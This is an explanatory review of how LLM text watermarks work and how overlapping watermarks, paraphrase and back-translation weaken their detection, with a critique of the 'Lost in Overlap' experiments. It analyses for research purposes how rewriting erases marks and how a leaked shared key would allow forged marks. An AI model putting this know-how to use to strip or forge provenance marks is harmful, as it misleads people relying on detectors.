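# Watermark collision: what happens when several LLM text watermarks overlap

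## How a text watermark works and how a second one weakens it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a large language model (LLM) picks. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with a secret number called the key can test a text for it. The watermark is meant to record a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and which systems processed it.

The usual watermark test works best when one watermarked model wrote the text and nobody changed it much afterwards. But a second model with its own watermark may rewrite or translate the text. *Lost in Overlap* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the presence of two or more watermarks in one text a watermark collision. The paper first appeared in March 2024 and then in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. It reports that the two watermarks compete, making one or both harder to detect. The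 way a watermark is added to a text and the way a detector counts it explain most of this effect.

### Green lists and the z-test

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the model draws the next token at random according to them. Often several tokens would do equally well, and a watermark works by influencing the choice among them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", where a random number determines which word is used.

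*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known scheme, usually called KGW. Before each token, the program feeds the key and the preceding token (or several of them) into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. That output seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, and the model then draws its token as usual. The lists change from one position to the next because the preceding token changes.

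Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e to the power δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If a green word and a red word were equally likely before, the green one now comes up 88% of the time. But if a red word had a 99% probability, it still comes up 93% of the time, even if all the alternatives are green. This is why watermarks are weak in low-entropy text, where the next token is nearly certain, such as memorised quotations or much computer code.

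Detection does not need the model. With the key, a detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Call the count g and the number of scored tokens T. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about γT times, so the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. If z is above a chosen threshold, the detector flags the text. The threshold fixes the false positive rate (FPR), the share of texts without the mark that the detector flags by mistake. On the usual normal approximation a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%, and a threshold of 4 gives about 3 in 100,000. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated texts of 200 tokens that held 159.5 green tokens on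 average, where chance would give 100. At the strict threshold of 4 the TPR was 98.4%.

### Three other ways to place the mark

KGW is vulnerable to rewriting because replacing one word makes the detector lose that word's signal and also rebuild the wrong green list for the next word. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) removed this dependence on context in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Their scheme, which Luo and colleagues label PRW, uses the key once to draw a single green list and keeps it for every position. The bonus and the z-test stay the same. A replaced word now damages only its own position, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the scheme tolerates twice as many edits as KGW. However, a fixed list is harder to keep secret, since a patient observer can work it out from word frequencies.

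SIR, introduced by Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*, derives the list from the meaning of the preceding text. An auxiliary language model turns that text into an embedding, a string of numbers that represents what the text is about. A small trained network converts the embedding into a value for every token in the vocabulary, almost always +1 or −1, and the program multiplies these values by δ and adds them to the logits. Passages with similar meanings get similar values, so replacing an earlier word with a synonym barely changes the list. The detector averages the values of the tokens used and checks whether the average is well above zero. Luo and colleagues point out that SIR has no key that a user can choose. The trained network serves as the key, so two parties running the same network would produce the same mark.

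KGW, PRW and SIR each add something to the logits, but SynthID-Text leaves them unchanged. Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it for the company's Gemini models and described it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Claude's watermark is a version of it. A hash of the key and (in the published experiments) the last four tokens gives every token a 0 or a 1 under each of several scoring functions. The model then draws candidates from its ordinary probabilities, duplicates allowed, and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. With three scoring functions, there are eight candidates and three rounds. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, ties are broken at random, and the final winner becomes the next token. A detector averages the scores of all the tokens in the text, and this average is higher than chance if the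 tournament picked them.

When each match in the tournament has two candidates, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without a watermark, averaged over the random seeds. Dathathri and colleagues call this "non-distortionary". The watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which the key makes reproducible.

### How two marks end up in one text

Watermarks can overlap through ordinary use, without anyone attacking them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise text written elsewhere, and the output can then carry Claude's mark. If the original text came from another company's watermarked model, the output has an upstream mark from the model that wrote it first and a downstream mark from the model that rewrote it.

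The strength of each watermark depends on how much of the text the second model changes. A proofreading model changes only a handful of words, so the first watermark stays nearly intact and the second may be too weak to detect. A translation model chooses every word, so little of a pattern in particular English tokens survives in French. Paraphrasing falls in between. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found that a watermarked rewriter leaves a strongly detectable mark on open-ended prose such as books, though most of their approaches worked poorly on code.

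When one model continues another's text, for example by writing the second half of an article, the two watermarks do not compete for the same words. Each half is still noise to the other watermark's detector. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) address such mixed documents with a test that searches for the continuous stretch of text with the highest z-score.

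*ByteMark* (2026) points out that the two companies' marks would be incompatible even if every provider adopted the same method. The companies will normally have different keys, and each applies the method through its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Here, "collision" means overlapping watermarks and the loss of detectability that may come with them, but the word has other meanings in this literature. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "pseudorandom collision" for repetition within a single text that carries a single watermark. When the same few words recur, the hash function receives the same input and returns the same value. Counting these repeats as independent evidence raises the false positive rate, so the common fix is to count each repeated sequence once. SynthID-Text also deals with the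 problem during generation. When a context recurs, the model samples without the watermark, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) explains. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) uses "watermark key collisions" for the reuse of keys when the supply of them is finite.

### A simplified illustration

In a text of T = 128 tokens with γ = 0.25, an average of 32 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. If the upstream model produced 64 green tokens, z would be about 6.5, far above any sensible threshold.

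Suppose a second watermarked model now rewrites the text at the same length. Let s be the share of scored positions where the first mark survives, and assume that the new tokens elsewhere are green under the first key only as often as expected by chance. The excess of green tokens then falls from 32 to 32s, and the first mark's score falls to about 6.5s. If the second mark is equally strong but takes hold only where the first was lost, its score is about 6.5(1−s).

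| Share s that survives | First mark | Second mark | Detected at 1% FPR (z above 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 1.3 | first only |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | both |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 | second only |

Both marks pass when s is between roughly 0.36 and 0.64. With the stricter threshold of 4, however, neither mark is detectable at an even split.

Detection also depends on length, because both scores grow with √T. A mark that fails in a short text can pass in a longer one. At s = 0.2 the first mark needs about 410 tokens to reach 2.33, and at an even split both marks reach 4 after about 190. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the same effect in their reliability study, in which people or models without a watermark rewrote the text. Paraphrases tend to reuse short runs of words from the original, so evidence of the mark accumulates as the text gets longer. After determined human paraphrasing,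 detecting the mark took about 800 tokens on average at an FPR of 1 in 100,000.

The illustration treats s as given, but s counts surviving scored positions, so it is smaller than the number of surviving words suggests. A KGW position survives only if both the word and the context used by the hash function survive, and a SynthID-Text position with a four-token context needs five tokens in a row to survive. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, measured the effect of small changes on the Gumbel-max watermark, which also depends on context. In 400-token texts, at a 1% significance level, replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 87.8% to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% that carried the strongest signal lowered it to 30.2%.

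Li and colleagues also formalize dilution by treating each token as carrying signal with some probability and as noise otherwise. If the model's choices stay reasonably open, even the best test needs the number of surviving positions to grow faster than the square root of the text's length, the same √T as before. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves for the same scheme that locating the surviving signal is strictly harder than detecting it. For a text with two marks, this suggests that one could sometimes establish that both models were involved without being able to tell which words came from which.

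### Why the second mark can do extra damage

Any rewriting lowers s, but there is good reason to think that a rewriter whose watermark uses a logit bonus lowers it further. For example, a rewriter without a watermark might keep the original word at some position 60% of the time. With a KGW or PRW mark and γ = 0.25, the original word is on the rewriter's red list three times out of four, and the bonus then makes other words more likely. If the green list also holds a quarter of the probability of the alternatives, the overall chance of keeping the original word drops from 60% to about 48% with δ = 2, and to about 24% with δ = 5. A stronger downstream mark therefore replaces more of the words that carried the upstream one.

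The same arithmetic shows that the simple illustration is flawed, because the two shares need not add up to one. With δ = 2, about 42% of the words that the rewriter keeps are green under its own key, compared with 25% by chance, so some kept words count for both marks. The shares would nearly add up to one in at least one design, Desyatirikov's variant of SynthID-Text, which treats the prompt as text already seen. When the model copied a passage from its prompt, the next word carried no mark. The standard code does not do this, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's version does.

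By contrast, a rewriter that uses SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary form produces any given paraphrase, averaged over keys, exactly as often as it would without a watermark. It should therefore damage the upstream watermark only as much as plain rewriting does. This is an inference from the definition of non-distortionary, which existing schemes do not fully meet. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* shows that they drift from the model's own probabilities when keys recur. Even so, results on logit-based watermarks may not apply to SynthID-Text in this form.

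### The "entangled" distribution

Luo and colleagues explain collision differently, arguing that each watermark gives text its own probability distribution and that a detector can find the mark only when the text follows that distribution. A second watermark imposes a second distribution, and the two combine into an "entangled" distribution, some complex function of the two. This matches neither original distribution, so both detectors may fail.

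The word "only" is the problem, because the KGW detector checks whether a text has more green tokens than a writer ignorant of the lists would produce, not whether it follows the pure watermarked distribution. Luo and colleagues' detection formula similarly counts a text as watermarked when its distribution departs from that of unmarked text. A text can easily differ from both the unmarked distribution and the pure watermarked one. In the even split above, 37.5% of the tokens are green under each key, compared with 50% for a pure watermark and 25% by chance. That text matches neither watermark's distribution, yet both detectors flag it at a 1% FPR.

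The argument also doesn't predict how far detection should fall, because it doesn't specify the function that combines the distributions. It would apply equally if the second model had changed only one word in a hundred. It would also apply to images, yet Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, found that various open-source watermarks can coexist in the same image, "contrary to intuition". And since paraphrasing without a watermark also shifts the distribution of words, the argument gives no reason why a watermarked paraphrase should weaken the first watermark more. The logit bonus does give a reason, but the size of the effect depends on how often real rewriters keep the original words, which only experiments can determine.

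## The collision experiments and what they show

Luo and colleagues measured how well each watermark survives when one watermarked model rewrites another's text. They had a model write texts with an upstream watermark, had a model rewrite each text with or without a watermark of its own, and ran the detectors on the results.

### The design

The upstream texts were continuations of passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each setting, Luo and colleagues used 1,000 texts of at most 128 tokens. They kept only texts with a clear watermark, which meant a z-score of at least 4.0 for KGW and PRW and a score of at least 0 for SIR. The threshold for a 1% FPR is well below 4.0, so this selection nearly guarantees that the detector finds a KGW watermark before any rewriting. Without this selection, output from the same models would start with a weaker watermark.

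Each scheme had a weak setting (δ = 2) and a strong setting (δ = 5). KGW and PRW used green lists containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and the two models had different keys. At the weak setting, SIR is a much stronger mark than KGW or PRW because it lowers the logits of the tokens it disfavours as well as raising the others. It changes the odds by a factor of about 55, compared with 7.4 for KGW and PRW.

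The experiments used three kinds of rewriting. In paraphrase, a model rewords the text. In back-translation, a model translates the text into French and back into English. In masked-word filling, the experimenters hide some words and a model fills the gaps. The main results for paraphrase and back-translation come from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, with further results for Qwen2-7B and the much smaller OPT-1.3B. Masked-word filling used RoBERTa-large, a model trained to predict missing words. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

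Luo and colleagues left out an "unbiased" scheme, whose developers had said that it does not withstand paraphrasing, and a "distortion-free" scheme that might not work with any key except the recommended one, when the experiment needed two keys. They also did not test SIR text with a SIR rewriter, because SIR has no key to vary. Their conclusion that collision threatens all logit-based watermarks thus rests on three schemes that add something to the logits, none of which is like SynthID-Text.

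In the 2024 preprint, Luo and colleagues tested only paraphrase and used LLaMA-2-13B for all the rewriting. For the 2025 version, they added Qwen2-7B, the other two kinds of rewriting, repeated rewriting and measurements of text quality. They also presented collision more explicitly as a way to attack watermarks. They had listed the 128-token limit as a limitation in the preprint, but they dropped that caveat from the later version without testing longer texts.

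### Results for paraphrased text

The table gives the results for text with a weak KGW mark, with LLaMA-2-13B as the rewriter and an FPR of 1%.

| Paraphrase | Upstream mark found | Downstream mark found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | – |
| Without a mark | 71.65% | – |
| With weak KGW | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| With weak PRW | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| With weak SIR | 3.4% | 90.09% |
| With strong KGW | 4.1% | 97.4% |

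Plain paraphrasing lowers detection by 28 percentage points, and paraphrasing with a weak KGW watermark lowers it by another 19. With 1,000 texts per condition, chance alone would rarely move rates in this range by more than about four points, so the extra loss is real. It fits the idea that a logit bonus pushes the rewriter away from the original words. The extra loss from weak KGW was smaller for some upstream watermarks. It was 12 points for weak PRW text and 3 points for weak SIR text, and the 3-point loss could be chance.

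Weak SIR did about as much damage as strong KGW, probably because its effect on the odds is much larger than the label suggests. Luo and colleagues describe KGW as less competitive than the other two schemes, but they did not compare marks of equal strength, so it is hard to rank the schemes from these experiments.

Strengthening the upstream mark helped it survive a paraphrase with a weak watermark but did little against one with a strong watermark. The detector found a strong KGW mark in 68.2% of texts after a weak KGW paraphrase and in 7.0% after a strong one. A stronger downstream mark generally erased more of the upstream one, except that both weak and strong PRW marks survived strong SIR paraphrasing more often than weak SIR paraphrasing (29.4% against 22.3% for weak PRW marks).

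The published tables contain some errors. In the main results for strong rewriters, the column headings are labeled as weak marks, though the captions and appendix make the intended setting clear. A more serious problem affects PRW text paraphrased with strong KGW. The entries for weak and strong upstream PRW are identical, at 14.6% for the upstream mark and 96.7% for the downstream one, and they also match exactly at FPRs of 5% and 10%. One set is almost certainly a copy of the other, so this pair cannot show whether a stronger PRW mark survives better.

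### Back-translation, masked words and repeated rewriting

Even without a second mark, back-translation did more damage than paraphrase. Detection of weak KGW fell from 99.9% to 44.8% after unmarked back-translation, to 41.9% when the translator used weak KGW, and to 28.5% when it used strong KGW. The effect of the strong mark is large, but the difference between the unmarked and weak results is small enough to be chance. When Luo and colleagues discuss possible attacks, they cite these three figures as paraphrase results, but the paraphrase results they refer readers to are 71.65%, 52.8% and 4.1%. They also write that they excluded KGW from back-translation because it does not survive translation well, yet their tables include it. Detection of weak SIR, a scheme designed to follow meaning, fell much further, from 87.9% to 5.6% after unmarked back-translation, which left almost nothing for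 a second mark to damage.

Some upstream marks became slightly easier to detect when the translator added a mark. Detection of weak PRW, for example, rose from 32.9% to 34.1% with weak KGW. Luo and colleagues suggest that two watermarks sometimes favour similar words and reinforce each other. At 1% FPR, none of the rises exceeds 1.2 points, and chance would explain them all. But at 10% FPR, detection of weak SIR rose from 26.3% to 32.4% when the translator used weak PRW. Chance is a less likely explanation for that rise, and the two schemes may have favoured some of the same words. Luo and colleagues set such cases aside as failures of the watermarks because nobody could tell who had marked the text. For anyone who uses a detector to identify the source, that failure matters as much as a lost mark.

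Masked-word filling with RoBERTa had little effect. With a mask rate of 60%, the average z-score of weak KGW text fell from 4.14 to 3.88 when the filler used weak KGW, and to 3.52 when it used strong KGW. The corresponding scores for strong KGW text were 6.72, 6.37 and 5.97. If the filler had replaced 60% of the words, the score of 4.14 should have dropped below 1.7, so RoBERTa probably put most of the original words back. The design called for a baseline of filling without a watermark, but the published scores don't include one, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from filling alone. The further drop from 3.88 to 3.52 is better evidence that the second watermark matters, because only its strength changed.

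The starting score of 4.14 is puzzling. Its standard deviation was 1.57, so many texts must have scored below 4.0, the minimum that Luo and colleagues say they required. Either they did not apply that minimum in this experiment, or they calculated the starting score differently from the score they checked against the minimum.

In the last experiment, models paraphrased the same text up to three times, adding a different watermark each time. Each watermark became harder to detect after later rounds. Luo and colleagues plot results only for paraphrasers that add a watermark, so the curves do not separate the effect of the new watermarks from that of repeated paraphrasing.

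### Is it hard to add a second mark?

Luo and colleagues argue that a weak watermark is easy to add to unmarked text but much harder to add to text that already has one. Their evidence is that the KGW detector finds a weak mark in 99.9% of texts written from scratch, but in no more than 25.1% of SIR-marked texts after a KGW paraphrase. They use this difference to detect watermarks without a key. They try to add a weak mark to a text, and if that fails, they suspect the text already has another.

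The comparison changes two things at once. A model that continues a web page can write almost anything, but a paraphrasing model must keep the meaning and often keeps the words. The freely written texts had also been selected for high z-scores. Testing the claim would require paraphrasing *unmarked* text with weak KGW and measuring how often the detector finds the mark. Luo and colleagues generated unmarked texts for comparison but report no such test. If the detector found the mark in only 20% of those paraphrases too, an upstream watermark would make no difference.

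There is also little reason to expect that it would. The downstream model treats a watermarked text like any other text, and the two keys are independent, so whether a word is green under the first does not predict whether it is green under the second.

Other researchers have put watermarks into unmarked text by rephrasing it, which is close to the missing test. *Waterfall* (Lau, Niu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to protect articles and code, and lists a second watermark as a threat separate from paraphrase and translation. Fernandez and colleagues measured the strength of such marks by rephrasing Wikipedia passages with Llama-3.1-8B and the Gumbel-max watermark. They examined outputs of 400 to 600 tokens, several times the length of Luo and colleagues' texts. They report the strength of the evidence as −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that unmarked text would score at least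 as high. Detection at 1% FPR requires a value of at least 2.

At a sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes a model's choices fairly predictable, the median for English was 1.83, so more than half of the texts would have failed the test even though there was no earlier watermark to interfere. The median rose to 3.81 at a temperature of 1.0 and to 8.15 at 1.2. Fernandez and colleagues also rephrased literary prose. One rephrased sample from Dickens, at most a few hundred words long, carried a very clear mark (p = 0.000017) at a temperature of only 0.7. The strength of the mark in a paraphrase of unmarked text therefore depends on the text, the model and the settings.

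These results come from a different watermark and newer models, so they cannot supply the missing number for KGW on LLaMA-2. But Gumbel-max gave the best balance of text quality and detectability under ordinary sampling, which suggests that weak KGW would have done no better at similar quality. At the least, paraphrasing fails to add a watermark often enough that such a failure isn't evidence of an earlier watermark.

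Another possible explanation for the low downstream detection rates is that LLaMA-2 sometimes copied the source text instead of paraphrasing it. In one example that Luo and colleagues print, the source is a KGW-marked passage about school construction. LLaMA-2's unmarked paraphrase changes only a capital letter and some punctuation, and its weak-KGW paraphrase copies the passage word for word. A verbatim copy keeps the whole upstream watermark and adds no new one. The weak-SIR paraphrase of the same passage rewords almost every sentence, which fits the very different detection rates for SIR. The printed samples are too few to show how often LLaMA-2 copied.

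The results for Qwen2-7B count more directly against the claim. Rewriting without a watermark cut detection of the weak KGW mark from 99.9% to 6%, and rewriting with a weak KGW mark cut it to 5.4%. The downstream mark was present in 83.3% of the texts. Across all six kinds of upstream mark, a weak downstream KGW mark was present in 72% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 18.3% to 28.2% in the LLaMA-2 paraphrases, so adding a weak mark to marked text was easy with Qwen2-7B. Since plain rewriting had already destroyed most of the upstream marks, the second watermark added almost nothing to the loss.

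The Qwen2 results call for some caution because their labels contradict each other. The caption describes paraphrases, the headings refer to a translator, and the accompanying text attributes the results to OPT-1.3B. The detection rates before rewriting also match those for LLaMA-2 exactly, so Qwen2 probably rewrote the same texts rather than writing new ones. The claim fails in either case, because most of the watermarked texts counted as weakly marked.

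Luo and colleagues' data contain hints that an upstream mark can interfere with a downstream one. In the LLaMA-2 paraphrases, six of the eight pairings with a weak rewriter had a lower downstream rate when the upstream mark was strong. For example, the rate for weak SIR fell from 90.09% on weak KGW text to 79.26% on strong KGW text. In the KGW–KGW pair, however, the rate rose slightly, from 19.8% to 21.5%. Strongly marked text is also less natural, which may change how a model rewrites it. Such interference may exist, but its effect is far smaller than the gap between 99.9% and 25.1%.

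The proposed detection method has no established error rate. With LLaMA-2, adding a weak KGW watermark would fail in about 80% of texts that already carry one, but nobody has measured how often it would fail in unmarked texts. With Qwen2, it would succeed in most marked texts, so the method would miss them.

### The cost to the text

Luo and colleagues write that text quality stays "largely stable" after a collision. They measure quality by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model, and by the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the paraphrase. A similarity of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

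The description is fair for weak KGW. Compared with an unmarked paraphrase of the same source texts, perplexity rose from 6.96 to 8.60 and similarity fell from 0.879 to 0.852. With strong KGW, perplexity more than doubled to 15.67 and similarity fell to 0.714. Back-translation with strong SIR raised perplexity from 8.82 to 33.35. Luo and colleagues are more careful in the appendix, where they say strong rewriters preserve meaning only "to some degree".

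Perplexity alone is a poor guide to text quality. Strong PRW lowered perplexity to 5.05, which would usually suggest better text, but similarity was only 0.722. A model that favours the same fixed list of words at every position can become repetitive, and repetitive text is easy to predict, which lowers perplexity. Fernandez and colleagues found that fixed-list marking often produced degenerate text and excluded the method from their experiments.

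Strong KGW reduces detection of the first watermark to 4.1%, but the paraphrases also drift noticeably from the original text. A provider that cares about output quality would have good reason to avoid a watermark that strong. The weak settings are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary overlap between commercial models, though SIR at its "weak" setting also raised perplexity to 12.28.

### How often at least one mark survives

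Someone who only wants to know whether AI was involved can run both detectors and accept a positive result from either. Luo and colleagues do not report how often that would work, but the detection rates for the two watermarks give a range. For the weak KGW pair, at least one watermark would be detected in no less than 52.8% of texts, the higher of the two rates, and no more than 72.6%, their sum. Reaching the maximum would require that no text tested positive for both.

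If the two detections were independent, the figure would be about 62%. It is probably higher, because near copies tend to keep the first watermark and lack the second, while heavily reworded texts do the opposite. Even the upper limit is hardly better than the 71.65% that the first detector alone achieved after paraphrasing without a watermark. In this setting, giving the rewriter its own watermark made it no easier to tell that AI was involved, and probably made it harder. Accepting a detection from either detector also raises the false positive rate, to as much as 2% if each detector has a rate of 1%.

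The limits are very different for other rewriters and upstream models. With a strong KGW rewriter, at least 97.4% of texts contain at least one mark, nearly always the downstream one. For the weak KGW pair in the Qwen2 results, the share with at least one mark is between 83.3% and 88.7%.

When OPT-1.3B wrote the upstream text, only 23.4% to 24.8% of the texts had any detectable mark. In the preprint, Luo and colleagues attributed the loss of OPT's marks to the gap between the two models, since LLaMA-2-13B is much more capable and may rewrite a weaker model's prose more heavily. That is plausible, but the OPT results include no unmarked paraphrase for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the second mark.

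## Watermarks designed to share a text

In the collision experiments, the second model damaged the first watermark mainly by replacing the words that carried it. This problem does not arise when one generator writes both marks, because it chooses each token once, under both keys. The marks still compete for the limited freedom in each choice, so whatever one uses is unavailable to the other.

### How much signal one token can carry

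The usual measure of this freedom is entropy, which is low when the next token is nearly certain. In *More Haste, Less Speed*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine how entropy limits watermarks built from several layers. SynthID-Text is one of these, since each round of its tournament is a layer with its own scoring function. If the candidate tokens have probabilities p, the chance that the chosen token scores 1 in a given layer is

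3/4 − (1/4) Σp²,

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities. Without a watermark the chance is 50%. For two equally likely tokens it rises to 62.5%, but if one token has a probability of 99%, it is only about 50.5%.

Each layer also leaves less entropy for the next. In the example with two equally likely tokens, the first layer gives them different scores half the time, which changes the odds from even to 3 to 1. As a result, the average chance that the chosen token scores 1 in the second layer falls to about 60.9%. Chen and colleagues prove that, averaged over keys, a distortion-free layer never increases entropy. For SynthID-Text and two other schemes, they show that the expected signal never increases either.

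They therefore tried weakening each layer by mixing 80% of the watermarked probabilities with 20% of the original ones. With 30 layers of SynthID-Text on Llama-3.2-3B, this raised detection in 150-token texts from 75.1% to 79.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 250 tokens, the gain was less than one percentage point. Results for the MCMark scheme suggest that the gain comes from leaving room for later layers. Weakening lowered detection from 86.6% to 77.1% when there was only one layer, but raised it from 91.8% to 93.7% when there were five.

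A single detector adds up the scores from all these layers. If the layers belonged to different companies, the company with the first layer would have little reason to weaken it. Weakening the layers also did little to protect the mark from rewriting. After a GPT model rephrased 250-token texts, the detector found the weakened SynthID-Text mark in only 13.0% of them, compared with 12.7% at full strength.

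### Combining two kinds of watermark

*From Trade-off to Synergy* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents SymMark, which combines a watermark that changes the logits with one that changes the random draw. The main version uses PRW's fixed green list and the Gumbel-max watermark. These work well together because Gumbel-max, averaged over keys, samples tokens according to the probabilities it receives, including any changes from the green-list bonus.

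Wang and colleagues tested three ways to combine a green-list watermark with a keyed-draw watermark. The serial version puts both marks in every token, and the parallel version alternates between them. The hybrid version adds the green-list bonus only at tokens where entropy is high, and uses the keyed draw only where the likely candidates have similar meanings. A text counts as watermarked if either detector finds its mark.

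On unaltered texts of about 200 tokens, the serial version had a TPR of 100% and no false positives. Each of the two marks alone already reached at least 99%, so altered texts allow a better comparison. Wang and colleagues altered texts in eight ways, including word deletion, translation and paraphrase, and measured the AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.987 for the serial version, 0.984 for the hybrid and 0.951 for the fixed green list alone.

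About two thirds of the serial version's gain over the fixed list came from a single test, in which only a fifth of the watermarked text remained, scattered through a longer document. The fixed list scored 0.807 there and the serial version 0.997, but Gumbel-max alone scored 0.995. Most of the gain therefore came from making up for a weakness of the fixed list that Gumbel-max does not share. On one of the paraphrasing tests, the serial version scored only slightly higher than the fixed list, at 0.965 compared with 0.961. The parallel version averaged about 0.89 over the eight tests, worse than the fixed list alone.

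The serial version also reduced quality the most, lowering the score for long answers to questions by 9.3%, compared with 1.8% for the hybrid. But the hybrid was slower, taking 15.6 seconds to generate 200 tokens, while the serial version took 8.7 seconds.

### A robust mark and a fragile one

A watermark that survives edits can lead a detector to attribute words to a model that never wrote them. For example, someone could reverse the meaning of a passage by changing a few words, and the detector would still attribute it to the model. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two watermarks, one that resists edits and one that breaks easily.

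The designers divide 30 tournament layers, like those of SynthID-Text, between a robust mark and a fragile mark, each with its own key. The robust mark's scores depend on the token and the one before it, so an edit affects only nearby scores. The fragile mark's scores depend on all the preceding text, so changing one word scrambles the scores of everything after it. Before hashing, the program standardises spaces, capital letters and lookalike characters, so that changes a reader would not notice are not reported as tampering. If the detector finds both marks, it reports that the text is intact. If it finds only the robust mark, it reports tampering, and if it does not find the robust mark, it reports no watermark.

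Feng and colleagues tampered with texts by replacing 5% or 10% of the tokens at random or by having a model reverse the sentiment. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of intact texts, their detector caught between 89.5% and 100% of the altered ones. No single watermark they tested caught more than 23.1%.

The fragile mark somewhat weakens the robust one. When each had half the layers, detection of the robust mark after paraphrase was 4 to 10 points lower than for SynthID-Text, which used all 30 layers for one mark. Giving the robust mark four of every five layers recovered more than half of that loss in every setting, and the detector still caught at least 89.5% of the tampering.

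Feng and colleagues also tried giving each token only one of the two signals. Detection of the robust mark in 50-token texts fell from 98.3% to 86.0%, and after translation into French and back it fell from 89.8% to 60.2%. These drops fit the weak results of SymMark's parallel version. Without a record of which tokens carry its mark, a detector must score them all, and half of them add only noise.

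Putting marks in different parts of a document has the same drawback on a larger scale. A mark that covers one third of a text gives a third of the z-score it would give if it covered the whole text, or about 58% if the detector tests only that third. A model that rewrites the whole document would still damage every mark.

An edit near the end of a text leaves most of the fragile mark intact, and the detector cannot distinguish a falsified passage from a proofread one. The design could still help with collisions. If a second company's model lightly edited a text, the first company could probably tell that the text had changed, though not which model had changed it. Feng and colleagues did not test a rewriter that adds its own watermark.

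### One mark for many models

The designs described so far place several marks in the output of one model. *ByteMark* has many models embed the same mark using a shared key. The mark is a pattern in bytes instead of tokens. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, represents each character as one to four bytes, which are the same whichever model wrote the text.

The process has four steps:

1. For each candidate token, the program takes the token's bytes one at a time. It feeds the shared key, up to eight preceding bytes of output and the byte itself into a keyed function, which returns a number between 0 and 1.
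2. The average of these numbers is the token's score.
3. The program adds δ = 2 to the logits of the quarter of the vocabulary with the highest scores, and the model draws its token as usual.
4. The detector later repeats the byte calculation on the published text and checks whether the average is well above one half.

If m is the number of distinct combinations of a byte and its context, and ū is their average score, the detector computes

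z = √(12m) (ū − 1/2).

The 12 appears because a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. A small shift in the average byte score is enough for detection. In 50 watermarked texts averaging about 430 bytes, the median z was 4.81, which corresponds to an average byte score of about 0.57.

ByteMark's detector works without information about how the model divided the text into tokens, which the KGW and SynthID-Text detectors need. Models divide text differently, so the word "watermark" is one token for Qwen2.5 but three for TinyLlama. *ByteMark* reports that with the right tokenizer and a 1% FPR, the KGW detector found 99.6% of watermarked texts and the SynthID-Text detector found all of them. With the wrong tokenizer, the rates on web text fell to 1.5% and 0.6%, about how often the detectors would flag unmarked text. ByteMark's rate was 99.5%.

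In another test, three models with different tokenizers took turns writing one text under the same key. A KGW detector found the signal only in the part written with its own tokenizer, while the ByteMark signal stayed level throughout. In the last test, other models rewrote texts from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The table shows the AUC for two specialised paraphrasers, Parrot and DIPPER, and a general model, Mistral-7B.

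| Mark in the original | Mark added by the rewriter | Parrot | DIPPER | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteMark | ByteMark, same key | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| ByteMark | None | 0.969 | 0.750 | 0.835 |
| KGW | None | 0.979 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| SynthID-Text | None | 0.980 | 0.704 | 0.792 |

In the first row, the rewriter wrote a new copy of the mark, so the result does not show that the original survived. The two copies don't conflict, because the words the rewriter keeps and the words it changes can all carry the same signal. The second row shows how much the scheme depends on rewriters taking part. A rewriter outside the scheme can weaken the mark severely, and ByteMark did worse than KGW with all three rewriters.

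The shared key creates a larger risk, because a leak from any one company exposes every participant's watermark. *ByteMark* suggests running the detector in a browser extension, but the extension would need the key. Anyone who extracted it could compute the same scores and write text that passes as watermarked. A detector on a company's server would avoid this, but people would have to send their texts to that company.

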